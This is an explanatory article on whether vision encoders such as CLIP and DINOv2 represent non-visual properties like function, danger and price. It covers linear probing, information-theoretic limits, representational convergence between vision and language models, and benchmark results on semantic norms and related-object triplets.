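# Whether vision models encode non-visual concepts such as function, use and value, and how to test for them

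## What it would mean for a vision model to encode a non-visual concept

A vision model is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and produces an output such as a label, a caption, or another image. Its vision encoder turns the image into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), which is the model's representation of the image. Later stages of the model usually work from the vector alone.

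Non-visual concepts are properties that a picture of an object does not settle, unlike shape and colour. They include what the maker intended the object for, what people usually do with it, what it costs and how it tastes. Researchers can nevertheless often predict these properties from a vision encoder's vectors. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) reports that encoders trained on images alone did about as well as language models at predicting what people say about objects, including what the objects are for. Whether such an encoder encodes the concept itself, or only visible features that go with it, depends partly on what "encode" means.

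### The kinds of encoder

Encoders fall into four families according to what they learn from. The oldest family learns from category labels. People sort images into classes such as "chair" or "spaniel", and training adjusts the network to predict each image's class. Max ViT, one of the models Oneata and colleagues tested, learned this way from ImageNet, a labelled collection that comes in versions of 1.3 million and 14 million images.

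Self-supervised encoders train without labels or captions, on a task derived from the images themselves. ViT-MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. DINOv2 learns by training a student network to match the output of a teacher network over 142 million images. Both self-supervised and label-trained encoders count here as vision-only models because they train without captions, although class labels do carry human knowledge about which things belong together.

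Language-supervised encoders learn from images paired with text. CLIP was trained on 400 million such pairs to give each image a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. SigLIP was trained in much the same way, but with a different loss function and about ten times as much data. In other models, such as PaliGemma, the encoder is trained further while supplying image input to a language model.

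Generative models learn to produce images, and researchers then use their internal activity as a representation. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. *Gen4U* (2026) reports that earlier work found such features strong on depth and camera position but weak on high-level meaning. It also reports that its own frozen generator is competitive on a wide range of visual tasks. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned image generator matches or beats specialist systems at both understanding and making images.

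Such results are harder to interpret when the model takes a text prompt. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) gave the model single nouns such as "bear" and tried to predict human ratings on 229 attributes, including danger and weight, from its representations at each stage. Prediction worked best at the final layers of CLIP's text encoder, which processes the prompt before image generation begins. If an image generator seems to encode danger, that information may therefore come from the word in the prompt.

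The families also differ in how much data they learn from, so a gap between CLIP and DINOv2 may not come from language. To separate the two causes, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Data or Language Supervision*) trained a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same images. The CLIP vectors were more sensitive to object categories and to text in the image, while the DINO vectors were more sensitive to colour and style.

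### How to read a representation

Most current encoders are vision transformers, which Joseph describes in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. The network cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block mixes information between patches and adds the result to its input. An extra vector, the class token, passes through the same blocks and gathers information about the whole image. Every layer has its own representation, so anyone claiming that a model encodes something has to say at which layer. Oneata and colleagues average the last layer's patch vectors within each photograph, then average the results over many photographs of the same kind of thing, such as knives, to get one vector for the concept.

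One way to read these vectors is to compare them. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The comparison takes in the whole vector at once. Two photographs may come out close because of shape, material or background, and the single number does not reveal which.

A linear probe asks about one property at a time. The researcher freezes the encoder, takes its vector z for each image, and fits a weighted sum

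ŷ = w · z + b

to known values of the property, such as danger ratings from 1 to 5. For a yes-or-no property, a further step turns the sum into a probability. The researcher then tests the fitted weights on objects that played no part in the fitting. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since they measure it without affecting it. Unlike cosine similarity, a probe can give no weight to the dimensions that have nothing to do with the property. But it also learns something of its own, so its score means little until one subtracts what chance or a control task would give (the difference is called selectivity).

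The known values usually come from semantic norms, which are lists or ratings of the properties that people associate with a concept. Oneata and colleagues started from a classic set in which volunteers wrote down properties of 541 concepts, and used the language model GPT-4o to extend it to 278 properties of 1,854 concepts. These labels apply to whole concepts, so every photograph of a knife gets the same value for danger.

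### One knife, several properties

The phrase "what an object is for" runs together several things that come apart even for a kitchen knife.

| Property | What settles it | How two knives that look the same could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance (it can cut) | Its material and form, and the abilities of whoever holds it | One is steel, the other painted rubber |
| Designed function (it is for preparing food) | What its maker intended | One maker meant it for cooks, the other for a shop-window display |
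| Customary use | The habits of the people around it | One chops onions, the other opens parcels |
| Price | The market and the object's history | One belonged to a famous chef |
| Danger | The blade, and also who can reach it | One lies in a locked drawer, the other beside a toddler |

Only the affordance is determined by the physical object and the person using it. Two physically identical knives would cut equally well in the same hand but could differ in designed function, because that depends on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes two identical garden paths, one worn unintentionally by people walking and the other made on purpose by the same walking. On the standard philosophical definition, only the second is an artefact. The entry treats this as a difficulty for the definition, and a reader may well doubt that the difference between the paths is important.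 But if a maker's intention does matter, it can't be discovered by inspecting the paths.

An artefact can also keep its function after it loses the matching affordance. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* calls the intended function of an artefact normative, meaning that it is what the artefact is supposed to do, which is why a knife can fail at it. A completely blunt knife is still for cutting, even though it no longer affords cutting. An artefact can also have affordances that are not part of its intended function, as when a good knife affords turning a screw although nobody designed it for that.

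Danger is a mixed case because how dangerous a knife is depends partly on its edge and partly on the circumstances. People can even disagree about whether kitchen knives are typically dangerous. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) class them as not dangerous in their title, *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, but many parents would call them dangerous.

### What no encoder can get from an image

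X is the image, Z is the encoder's vector for it, and Y is the property in question. After training, the encoder is a fixed function, Z = f(X), so identical images get identical vectors. If photos of the rubber knife and the steel one are identical, no probe can use Z to tell the knives apart.

Information theory gives the general form of this limit, the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) has a short proof, which splits the information that image and vector jointly carry about the property in two ways:

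I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z).

Because Z is computed from X alone, it adds nothing about Y once X is known, so I(Y; Z | X) = 0. The last term cannot be negative. It follows that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A similar limit applies to classification errors. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves, for two classes, that the best possible classifier working from processed data errs at least as often as the best one working from the original data. Suppose that nine in ten objects with exactly the same appearance are real knives and the tenth is a prop. The best policy is to answer "real" every time, which is wrong one time in ten. From appearance alone, an encoder can encode at most how likely such an object is to be a real knife.

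Training on captions does not raise this ceiling. Captions can teach a network which appearances tend to go with which prices, and so bring it closer to the ceiling, but for a new knife the encoder still receives only an image. That image, X, may also show the knife's surroundings, such as a chopping board or a price tag, so two look-alike knives in different surroundings produce different images. A text-guided generator also receives a prompt, which can carry information that the picture lacks.

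In most tests in this field, a model could score highly from images alone because the labels apply to kinds of objects rather than to individual objects. An image that is enough to identify a knife is also enough to establish that "knives are used for cutting", so the model doesn't need to distinguish a real knife from a rubber prop.

The inequality also shows that "contains information about" is too weak a meaning for "encode". The raw pixels contain as much information about an object's price as any layer computed from them can, yet nobody would say that a list of pixels has a concept of price. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file shown as a dump of computer code. A person could act in time only on the photograph. In ResNet-50, a network trained on category labels, their probes for the image's category were wrong 99% of the time at the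 input and 31% at the last block they measured. Later layers cannot contain more information about the category than the input does, so the error fell because that information became easier for the probes to read.

Some researchers therefore measure information relative to a reader with limited powers. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted message, from which a linear reader can learn almost nothing until some function decrypts it. Decryption creates usable information, though it creates no information in the classical sense. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) similarly finds that the inequality no longer holds for a reader who has seen only a limited amount of data, so processing can add information for that reader.

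### From appearance to property

Whichever view is right, the encoder therefore works from appearance. The views differ on how it gets from appearance to the non-visual property, and there are at least three routes.

An encoder may detect a visible feature that bears directly on a non-visual property. A thin, bright edge suggests that an object can cut, even if the object belongs to no familiar kind. Or the encoder may recognise a category whose members usually have the property. Knives are usually kept in kitchen drawers, and a network that separates knives from other things makes this easy to predict, even though nothing in a knife's shape shows it. Finally, the representation may be organised by the property across things that look nothing alike, so that the vectors for a knife, a tiger and a bottle of bleach share something that those for a spoon, a zebra and a bottle of milk lack. Only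 this last arrangement looks much like having the concept of danger.

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, studied a case where one cue, colour, can be removed. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, turned them grey and evened out the brightness. They then trained probes to predict each object's typical colour and tested them on objects not used in training. Across five encoders, probes on the best layers were correct 40% to 44% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. As a check, the researchers also used pictures of objects that had been given the wrong colour. After these pictures were turned grey, probes could not recover the false colour but could still recover the typical one.

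Much of the information about an object's usual colour seems to come from its category. In the later layers of four of the encoders, the colour probe's answer matched the usual colour of the object predicted by a second probe in roughly 55 to 65% of cases, even when the second probe misidentified the object. But the two probes disagreed in many cases, and in some models colour was easiest to read at a layer before object recognition peaked, so texture or a coarser grouping probably contributes too. Chen and colleagues warn against extending the result to function or affordance, where there is no equivalent of turning the picture grey.

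It is harder to show that a model groups unlike categories by a shared property, but a study of text gives a good example. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers to pick out dangerous things from word vectors, which a network had learned from news articles. Most of the dangerous examples were weapons, but the classifiers also labelled cocaine, oxycodone and the rhinoceros as dangerous, and the giraffe and the zebra as not dangerous. A probe trained on a mixture of weapons, drugs and predators may still learn only a list of dangerous categories and nothing that unites them. Hepatitis C is harder to explain that way, because every classifier got it right even though the set held only one other disease-like item, "allergy", but it is a single word. A convincing test for images would train the probe on blades and test it on poisons.

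### Three strengths of "encode"

The weakest claim worth making is that a simple probe can read the property out of the representation. A stronger claim is that the property organises the geometry of the representation, so that objects which share it lie near one another even without a probe to pick out the relevant direction. Sommerauer and Fokkens's results on word vectors show the difference. On danger, their classifiers scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a method that took the nearest neighbours of the average vector for dangerous things scored 0.61. For "is used in cooking" the scores were 0.98 and 0.29, though the counterexamples there came from a narrow range of categories, which may have inflated the classifiers' score. Food and utensils are far apart in the space as a whole, but some combination of dimensions marks both as belonging to cooking.

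The strongest claim is that the model's later computation uses the property. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly sort the meanings of "representation" in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels. A state may carry information, hold it in a usable form, or hold information that is actually used. Probing and comparisons of geometry both test for the second level, so neither shows that later computation depends on what the researcher has found. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) cites an experiment in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task and that the experimenters had inserted at random into half the inputs.

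Chen and colleagues asked PaliGemma for the typical colour of the object in a grey picture. The model answered correctly 4% of the time, while a probe on its language model's internal states reached 43%. They caution that answers also reflect habits of wording, so the gap does not prove that the information went unused. It does show that a probe can score much higher than the model's own answers.

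In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing whether a model uses information by removing or changing that information inside the model and checking whether later stages change as predicted. Joseph ran a similar test, altering the output of one component in a late layer of a vision transformer, which switched its answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". Those are visible categories. The same experiment is harder for price or purpose because the researcher must find a component that encodes an object's purpose and not just what kind of object it is.

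There are three competing views on how vision encoders handle non-visual concepts. The first is that encoders can learn these concepts from images alone, because things with the same use or value share parts, settings and nearby objects across millions of photographs. The second is that encoders also need language, because captions group things that training on images alone would not. The third is that encoders learn only visual correlates of these concepts, so a probe that seems to detect function or price is detecting sharp edges, shiny surfaces and recognisable kinds of object.

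## The view that images alone are enough

Those who think images are enough start from the fact that an object's use affects both its form and what appears near it. A knife and a chopping board look different, but they turn up in the same photographs because people use them together. A chair has a seat at about knee height because people sit on it, and a saucepan has a long handle because the pan gets hot. A vision encoder has to compress millions of photographs into short vectors, and it can do so more efficiently if it learns which forms and surroundings tend to go together. On this view, captions may speed up learning, but they add little that more photographs would not.

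The claim is only that an encoder can learn what knives are usually for, not that it can pick out a rubber copy.

### How co-occurrence could carry meaning

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They imagine a world of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a text. They then consider a contrastive learner that receives pairs of images and has to classify each pair as either from events close together in time or picked at random.

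The best way to judge a pair is by how much more often its members occur together than chance would predict. A learner that scores each pair by the inner product of its two vectors therefore ends up, with enough data and a flexible enough network, at

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. Suppose that knives appear in 1% of photographs and chopping boards in 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, they would share 0.005% of photographs. If they in fact share 0.2%, the ratio is 40 and its natural logarithm is about 3.7, so training pulls the two vectors together however different the objects look.

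The same reasoning applies to a learner that sees only texts. If every event produces exactly one image and one text, and no two events share an image or a text, then images occur together exactly as often as the matching texts do. Both learners therefore arrive at the same table of similarities, which describes the events behind the images and texts. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours, building vectors from how often colours occur near one another in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The resulting arrangement roughly matched those in language models and human perception. Because colour is visible, the result is only weak evidence about function.

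Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and texts do not pair off one to one. Their counterexample is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph conveys. They suggest that the information shared by images and text limits how far models will agree. For a property such as price, the whole dispute is about how much of what people know is also present in photographs. The proof also covers only contrastive learners, which excludes ViT-MAE and DINOv2, although Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that networks trained on prediction pick up similar statistics.

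Co-occurrence also reveals an object's setting more directly than its purpose. Knives, colanders and tea towels all appear in kitchens, but only knives are for cutting. An encoder that relied on surroundings alone would learn only that they are kitchen objects. To learn that knives are used for cutting, it would have to combine surroundings with form, and the formula does not guarantee that it will.

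### Whether vision and language models converge

Huh and colleagues then propose that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the hypothesis is right, a large enough vision model should learn much of the same knowledge as a language model, and captions would mainly reduce the amount of training data it needs.

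To test it, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model, and for its caption the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score for a pair i is the share of neighbours that match,

s(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k, with k = 10,

averaged over all pairs. More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

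Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that vision and language models agree only coarsely. Among 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. Among millions, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The agreement between vision and language held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its size, a setting that tests for broad categories.

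Later work has restored part of the case for convergence. The Wikipedia captions are short and noisy. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement rises above 0.3 with clean, informative captions. That is higher than the agreement between CLIP's own image and text encoders, but well below the figure of about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues found the trend again when they used detailed captions, with a correlation of 0.66 between a language model's agreement with a vision model and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But they too used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so the objection about coarseness still applies to their result.

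There is some evidence of finer agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the images people prefer for a caption align more closely with a language model's vector for that caption than the images they reject do.

Researchers also disagree about how simple the relation between the two kinds of model is. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the internal directions that push a model towards saying a particular word or predicting a particular class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including for words not used in the fitting. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, a mismatch they trace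 to the data and expect to persist at any scale. The two findings may be compatible, since a rotation could approximately match whole words while the finer structure still differs.

Coarse agreement might be enough for function, because "used for cutting" applies to knives in general. But a similarity score does not show which properties produce it. A vision model and a language model may both place a knife near a sword because the two objects are blades, even if neither model represents what blades are for. Probes address this more directly because each one tests a single named property.

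### Predicting 278 properties from photographs

The main evidence of this kind comes from Oneata and colleagues. They used 1,854 concrete objects from THINGS, a database with several checked photographs of each object. For the properties, they started with the McRae norms, a set of volunteers' lists containing 2,524 properties. They dropped properties that applied to fewer than five concepts and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which left 278.

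The volunteers had often left out true but unremarkable facts, recording that a tiger has teeth but not that a cat does. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o about every combination of concept and property, more than 515,000 in total. The number of concepts labelled "is dangerous" rose from 121 to 299, and the number labelled "tastes good" rose from 28 to 335. For the ten properties they checked, GPT-4o confirmed 94 to 100% of the volunteers' entries. That check cannot detect cases where GPT-4o assigns a property to a concept that lacks it. If GPT-4o tended to give every member of a category the same answer, any encoder that recognises categories could also predict the labels more easily.

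Each property then got its own probe, a logistic regression on one averaged vector per concept. The researchers split the concepts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. They did this twice with different splits. They scored the probes with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision P is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall R is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 selectivity subtracts the score expected from a probe that knows only how common the property is, which comes to 11.4 points on average.

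The second set of labels came from Binder and colleagues, whose volunteers used a seven-level scale to rate concepts on 65 aspects of experience, such as brightness, pain and arm movement. THINGS contains 155 of those concepts. Here the probes predicted the average rating, and the score is the root mean squared error.

| Model | What it learned from | F1 selectivity, 278 properties (higher is better) | Error on Binder ratings (lower is better) |
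|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | Nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| ViT-MAE | Images | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| GloVe | Text (fixed word vectors) | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| Max ViT (14 million images) | Images and category labels | 43.3 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text (language model) | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| Swin-V2 | Images, almost certainly with category labels | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| CLIP image encoder | Images and captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
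| Gemma | Text (language model) | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |

DINOv2 beat GloVe, whose vectors come from counts of which words occur together in 840 billion words of web text, and nearly matched DeBERTa. This is a strong result for a network trained without captions or labels, but it is still far from capturing everything people know about objects. DINOv2's probes were right about 60% of the time when they answered "yes", and they missed almost half of the true cases.

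### The labels behind Swin-V2

On their project page, Oneata and colleagues conclude that self-supervised vision models are "surprisingly good" at predicting such properties. Their best example is Swin-V2, which they say was trained to fill in hidden image patches using SimMIM. But the version they used was almost certainly trained on category labels instead.

The appendix by Oneata and colleagues names the file they used, and its Hugging Face download page, *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k*, is tagged "Image Classification" and "imagenet-22k". *Swin Transformer V2* (2021), the paper that introduced the architecture, describes a self-supervised stage only for the largest version, which has three billion parameters, and even that version is then trained on class labels. The version that Oneata and colleagues used has 197 million parameters and is not among the models that *SimMIM* (2021)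 reports training. A smaller version assigns each image to one of about 21,000 ImageNet classes, according to Hugging Face's *Swin Transformer v2 (tiny-sized model)*, and *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) lists it as "Supervised". The Hugging Face page for the smaller version also lists SimMIM, a self-supervised method, among the improvements of the whole Swin-V2 family, which may be how the confusion arose.

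This weakens the claim that images alone are enough but doesn't overturn it. Among models trained on neither labels nor captions, DINOv2 now has the best score, 44.5, which is 5.3 points behind Gemma and 5.6 behind SigLIP. Swin-V2 was about 3 points behind each. Labels may also explain why Swin-V2 beat DINOv2 after training on a tenth as many images, because learning to separate thousands of named kinds would help a model predict the properties of kinds.

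Because Max ViT scored below Swin-V2, Oneata and colleagues suggested that training on labels makes models worse at learning non-visual properties. The comparison doesn't support this suggestion if both models were trained on labels.

ViT-MAE and DINOv2 appear to have been trained without labels. One sentence in the study describes a ViT-MAE model as "label-supervised", but it lists Max ViT's dataset, so it probably refers to that model. The checkpoint in the appendix, vit-mae-large, fits the paper's description of a network that only reconstructs images. ViT-MAE's score of 35.6, below GloVe's, shows that training on images does not reliably produce this knowledge. DINOv2 was trained on about a hundred times as many images, but also on a different task, so the comparison cannot establish that the extra images made the difference.

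Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of model size by repeating their test of typical colour on four sizes of DINOv2. Accuracy on the grey pictures rose steadily from 41.8% for the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, to 48.0% for the largest, with 1.1 billion. Those who think images are enough would predict this rise. However, object recognition also improved with size, so the larger models may just have been better at identifying the objects.

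### Function, danger and experience

Oneata and colleagues sorted the properties into ten types. Properties about kinds, movement and taste were the easiest to predict. On the "functional" and "encyclopedic" types, vision encoders, especially those trained with captions, generally did better than fixed word vectors such as GloVe's, and to some extent better than Gemma and DeBERTa. This is surprising because one would expect text to have the advantage on these two types.

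The scores behind these averages vary widely between properties. Gemma scored 51.0 on "is dangerous", which is classed as an encyclopedic property, compared with 44.8 for CLIP's image encoder and 38.7 for Swin-V2. Photographs seem to be a poor substitute for text here, which makes sense because many dangerous things look harmless and people often write about danger.

Strong text models also did relatively better on the Binder ratings. DeBERTa trailed Swin-V2 on the 278 properties but had a clearly smaller error than it on the ratings, where Gemma did best. Ratings related to sound were among the hardest for every kind of model. These differences call for some caution, because each probe had only about 124 concepts to learn from, fewer than the entries in a typical encoder's vector. Small gaps, such as the one between SigLIP and DeBERTa, may mean little.

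One of the mistakes supports the idea that an encoder's vector for an object also reflects the things around it in photographs. The probes on Swin-V2 and on CLIP's image encoder both predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, presumably because photographs of tablecloths usually contain tables. Information about an object's surroundings can therefore cause errors about the object itself. An encoder that links knives with cutting because of nearby chopping boards could link the boards with cutting in the same way.

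The models tended to do well on the same properties, even across vision and language. Models of every kind did best on "is mammal" and worst on "different sizes". Oneata and colleagues take this as a further sign of convergence, but it may show only that some properties are easier for all models. Two encoders could share this pattern while organising information quite differently.

### Properties that follow categories

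Oneata and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. A probe learns from the list of concepts that have a property, and that list may closely match a visible category. For example, everything that tastes sweet is food, and everything that eats grass is an animal. A probe that recognised only animals would therefore have some success in predicting which things eat grass.

To see how much this matters, they calculated what share of each property's concepts belongs to a single one of the broad supercategories in THINGS, then correlated that share with the probe's score. The correlation was 0.594 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.552 for DINOv2 and 0.545 for Swin-V2. Squaring these figures shows that the overlap is associated with 35% of the variation in scores between properties for CLIP and about 30% for the other two.

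An untrained SigLIP network gave a correlation of 0.339, so some of it exists before any learning. Members of a supercategory often share colours and outlines, and even random weights preserve some of that similarity. Training then strengthens the correlation, as one would expect if encoders mainly learn to tell kinds of thing apart.

Text models show the same pattern, with 0.578 for FastText, another set of fixed word vectors, and 0.543 for Gemma. Reliance on categories is therefore not specific to vision models, and it does not explain away their near-parity with language models. But the claim goes beyond parity, and if both kinds of model predict "is eaten" by recognising food, their results do not show that either represents eating. The correlation does not establish that they predict it this way, because a property that closely follows a category might also be easy to read for other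 reasons. A probe would have to separate members of the same category, such as dangerous and harmless animals, to show that it uses more than category information.

### Writing inside photographs

Images still contain language after captions and labels are removed, because they include signs, packaging and screenshots. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether encoders learn from this writing. They printed each of 1,481 words and names on 96 text-free photographs. They then took the encoder's vector for each printed photograph and subtracted its vector for the same photograph with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. They averaged these differences to get a direction for each word, then checked which words had similar directions.

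In the two largest models of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, 60% of countries had their capital among their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.6% expected by chance. The figure for CLIP, which is trained with captions, was 55%. Brands in the same industry also grouped together. In one of the two DINOv3 models, DINOv3-H, the direction for a printed word such as "tiger" often pointed towards photographs of the thing it names. For more than half of 200 such words, the right category ranked first out of 1,000.

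Without training on any captions, these encoders learned to associate Berlin with Germany as its capital, which is about as non-visual as a fact can be. This is the clearest evidence so far that training on images alone can teach something that an object's appearance doesn't show. Other relations were much weaker. The better of the two models found a synonym among the ten nearest words only 10% of the time, compared with 69 to 74% for text encoders.

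Gjølbye and colleagues could not determine where the knowledge came from. The names of a country and its capital might appear in pictures of similar scenery, or they might appear together in writing. The second explanation is plausible because DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where text is common. If it is right, the encoder learned from language written in the images. That would still count as learning from images, but it would not support the original argument about knives and chopping boards. DINOv2 and ViT-MAE showed no such grouping of words by meaning, so writing probably contributed little to their scores on the 278 properties.

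## The view that language supplies what images lack

A photograph of a corkscrew shows a twisted piece of metal with a handle, and a caption may add that it opens wine bottles or was a wedding present. On the second view, a vision encoder learns about uses, occasions and associations mainly from words. A corkscrew and a wine glass look different, but people write about them in similar ways, so training on captions gives their photographs similar vectors. DINOv3 may have learned some of this from text on signs and packaging, whereas every image in CLIP's training data came with text.

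### How training on captions works

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their captions, turns every image and every caption into a vector, and scores every possible pairing:

s(i, j) = cos(image i, caption j) / τ,

where τ is a small number that sets how much differences in similarity count. For each image, the loss is low if its own caption scores well above the others:

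L(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)) ].

Suppose a photograph of a corkscrew scores 3 with its own caption, 2 with a caption about a wine glass and 1 with a caption about a bicycle. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the first score and lower the other two. It also computes a loss for matching each caption to the right image, and averages the two losses. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), CLIP learns "high-level concepts beyond appearance alone" in this way.

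Training moves the image vectors for the corkscrew and the wine glass closer together by moving both towards captions that mention wine, which the text encoder gives similar vectors. The loss never compares the two images directly. Class labels don't have this effect, because they make every wrong class equally wrong. *Can Deep Neural Networks Match the Related Objects?* (2017) gives the example of a label-trained network that, when shown a castle, gave "palace" a probability of 65.9% and "castle" only 0.19%.

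Captions can also omit an object's function. Someone who photographs a kitchen knife may write only "my new knife". When a corkscrew and a wine glass appear in the same batch, the contrastive loss also pushes the corkscrew's photograph away from the wine glass's caption. Training on captions therefore rewards separating related things as well as bringing them together, and only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

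### Related objects and look-alikes

One test is whether an encoder places related objects closer together than objects that merely look alike. Psychologists created POPORO, a set of 400 picture triplets, to study how people process related objects. Each triplet has a query, a related object and an unrelated one. *Testing the Identical Effect on Predicted and Actual Memory Through Pictorial Stimuli* gives the example of a carrot, a rabbit and a pump. Every object appears alone on a white background, so an encoder can't match the carrot to the rabbit because both appear in one picture.

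A 2026 benchmark ran these triplets through 20 pretrained models and added 1,000 triplets of its own, called PoporoIN, made from ImageNet photographs. None of the models received any training for the task. A model gets a triplet right if

cos(query, related) > cos(query, distractor).

The benchmark classifies each triplet by its related object and its distractor. The related object is either taxonomic, meaning the same kind of thing as the query (harmonica and guitar), or thematic, meaning part of the same situation (bathtub and tap). The distractor resembles the query in either colour or shape. POPORO has 215 taxonomic and 185 thematic triplets, with 170 colour distractors and 230 shape distractors. PoporoIN has 500 of each.

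To make PoporoIN, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the list of ImageNet classes, asked for related pairs and look-alikes, and reviewed the results by hand. The prompt for taxonomic pairs asked for objects with the same purpose or the same basic category, so a high taxonomic score on PoporoIN does not show whether a model groups objects by purpose or by category.

The table gives, for some of the models, the percentage of triplets each got right. ResNet-50 is an older, convolutional kind of network, VICReg is a self-supervised training method, and "base" and "large" are two sizes of vision transformer.

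| Encoder | What it learned from | POPORO, all | Taxonomic | Thematic | PoporoIN, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | Images | 43.75 | 49.30 | 37.30 | 53.60 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | Category labels | 48.25 | 51.63 | 44.32 | 55.90 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Captions | 66.25 | 74.88 | 56.22 | 68.90 |
| Supervised base transformer | Category labels | 63.75 | 74.42 | 51.35 | 74.20 |
| DINOv2, base | Images | 69.50 | 76.28 | 61.62 | 63.40 |
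| CLIP, base | Captions | 74.00 | 84.19 | 62.16 | 73.30 |
| DINOv2, large | Images | 74.75 | 80.00 | 68.65 | 63.40 |
| CLIP, large | Captions | 84.75 | 90.70 | 77.84 | 77.90 |

CLIP beat the image-only model of the same type in every pairing, by 22.5 points on POPORO for ResNet-50 and by 10 points for the large transformers. Another CLIP model, trained on two billion captioned images, had the best POPORO score, 86%. Most models made more errors with shape distractors than with colour distractors. On POPORO, the base DINOv2 scored 80% against distractors of the same colour and 62% against distractors of the same shape.

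If captions bring together things that look different, they should help most with thematic pairs. This was not the case on POPORO, where the large CLIP led the large DINOv2 by 9.2 points on thematic triplets and 10.7 on taxonomic ones. Between the two base models, the lead on thematic triplets was only half a point. On PoporoIN, the large models did show the expected pattern, with CLIP leading by 20.4 points on thematic triplets and 8.6 on taxonomic ones. But language models proposed the PoporoIN pairs, and the benchmark's makers suspect that people often mention these thematic pairs together in text, which would favour CLIP.

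### Scores below one half

VICReg got 175 of the 400 POPORO triplets right, fewer than the 200 expected from guessing. The standard error of a score p on n triplets is

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

which for a guesser on 400 triplets is 2.5 points. VICReg's score of 43.75% is therefore 2.5 standard errors below one half, and a guesser would land that far from 50% only about 1% of the time. On thematic triplets alone its score is about 3.5 standard errors below. The encoder was evidently not guessing: it tended to prefer the distractor.

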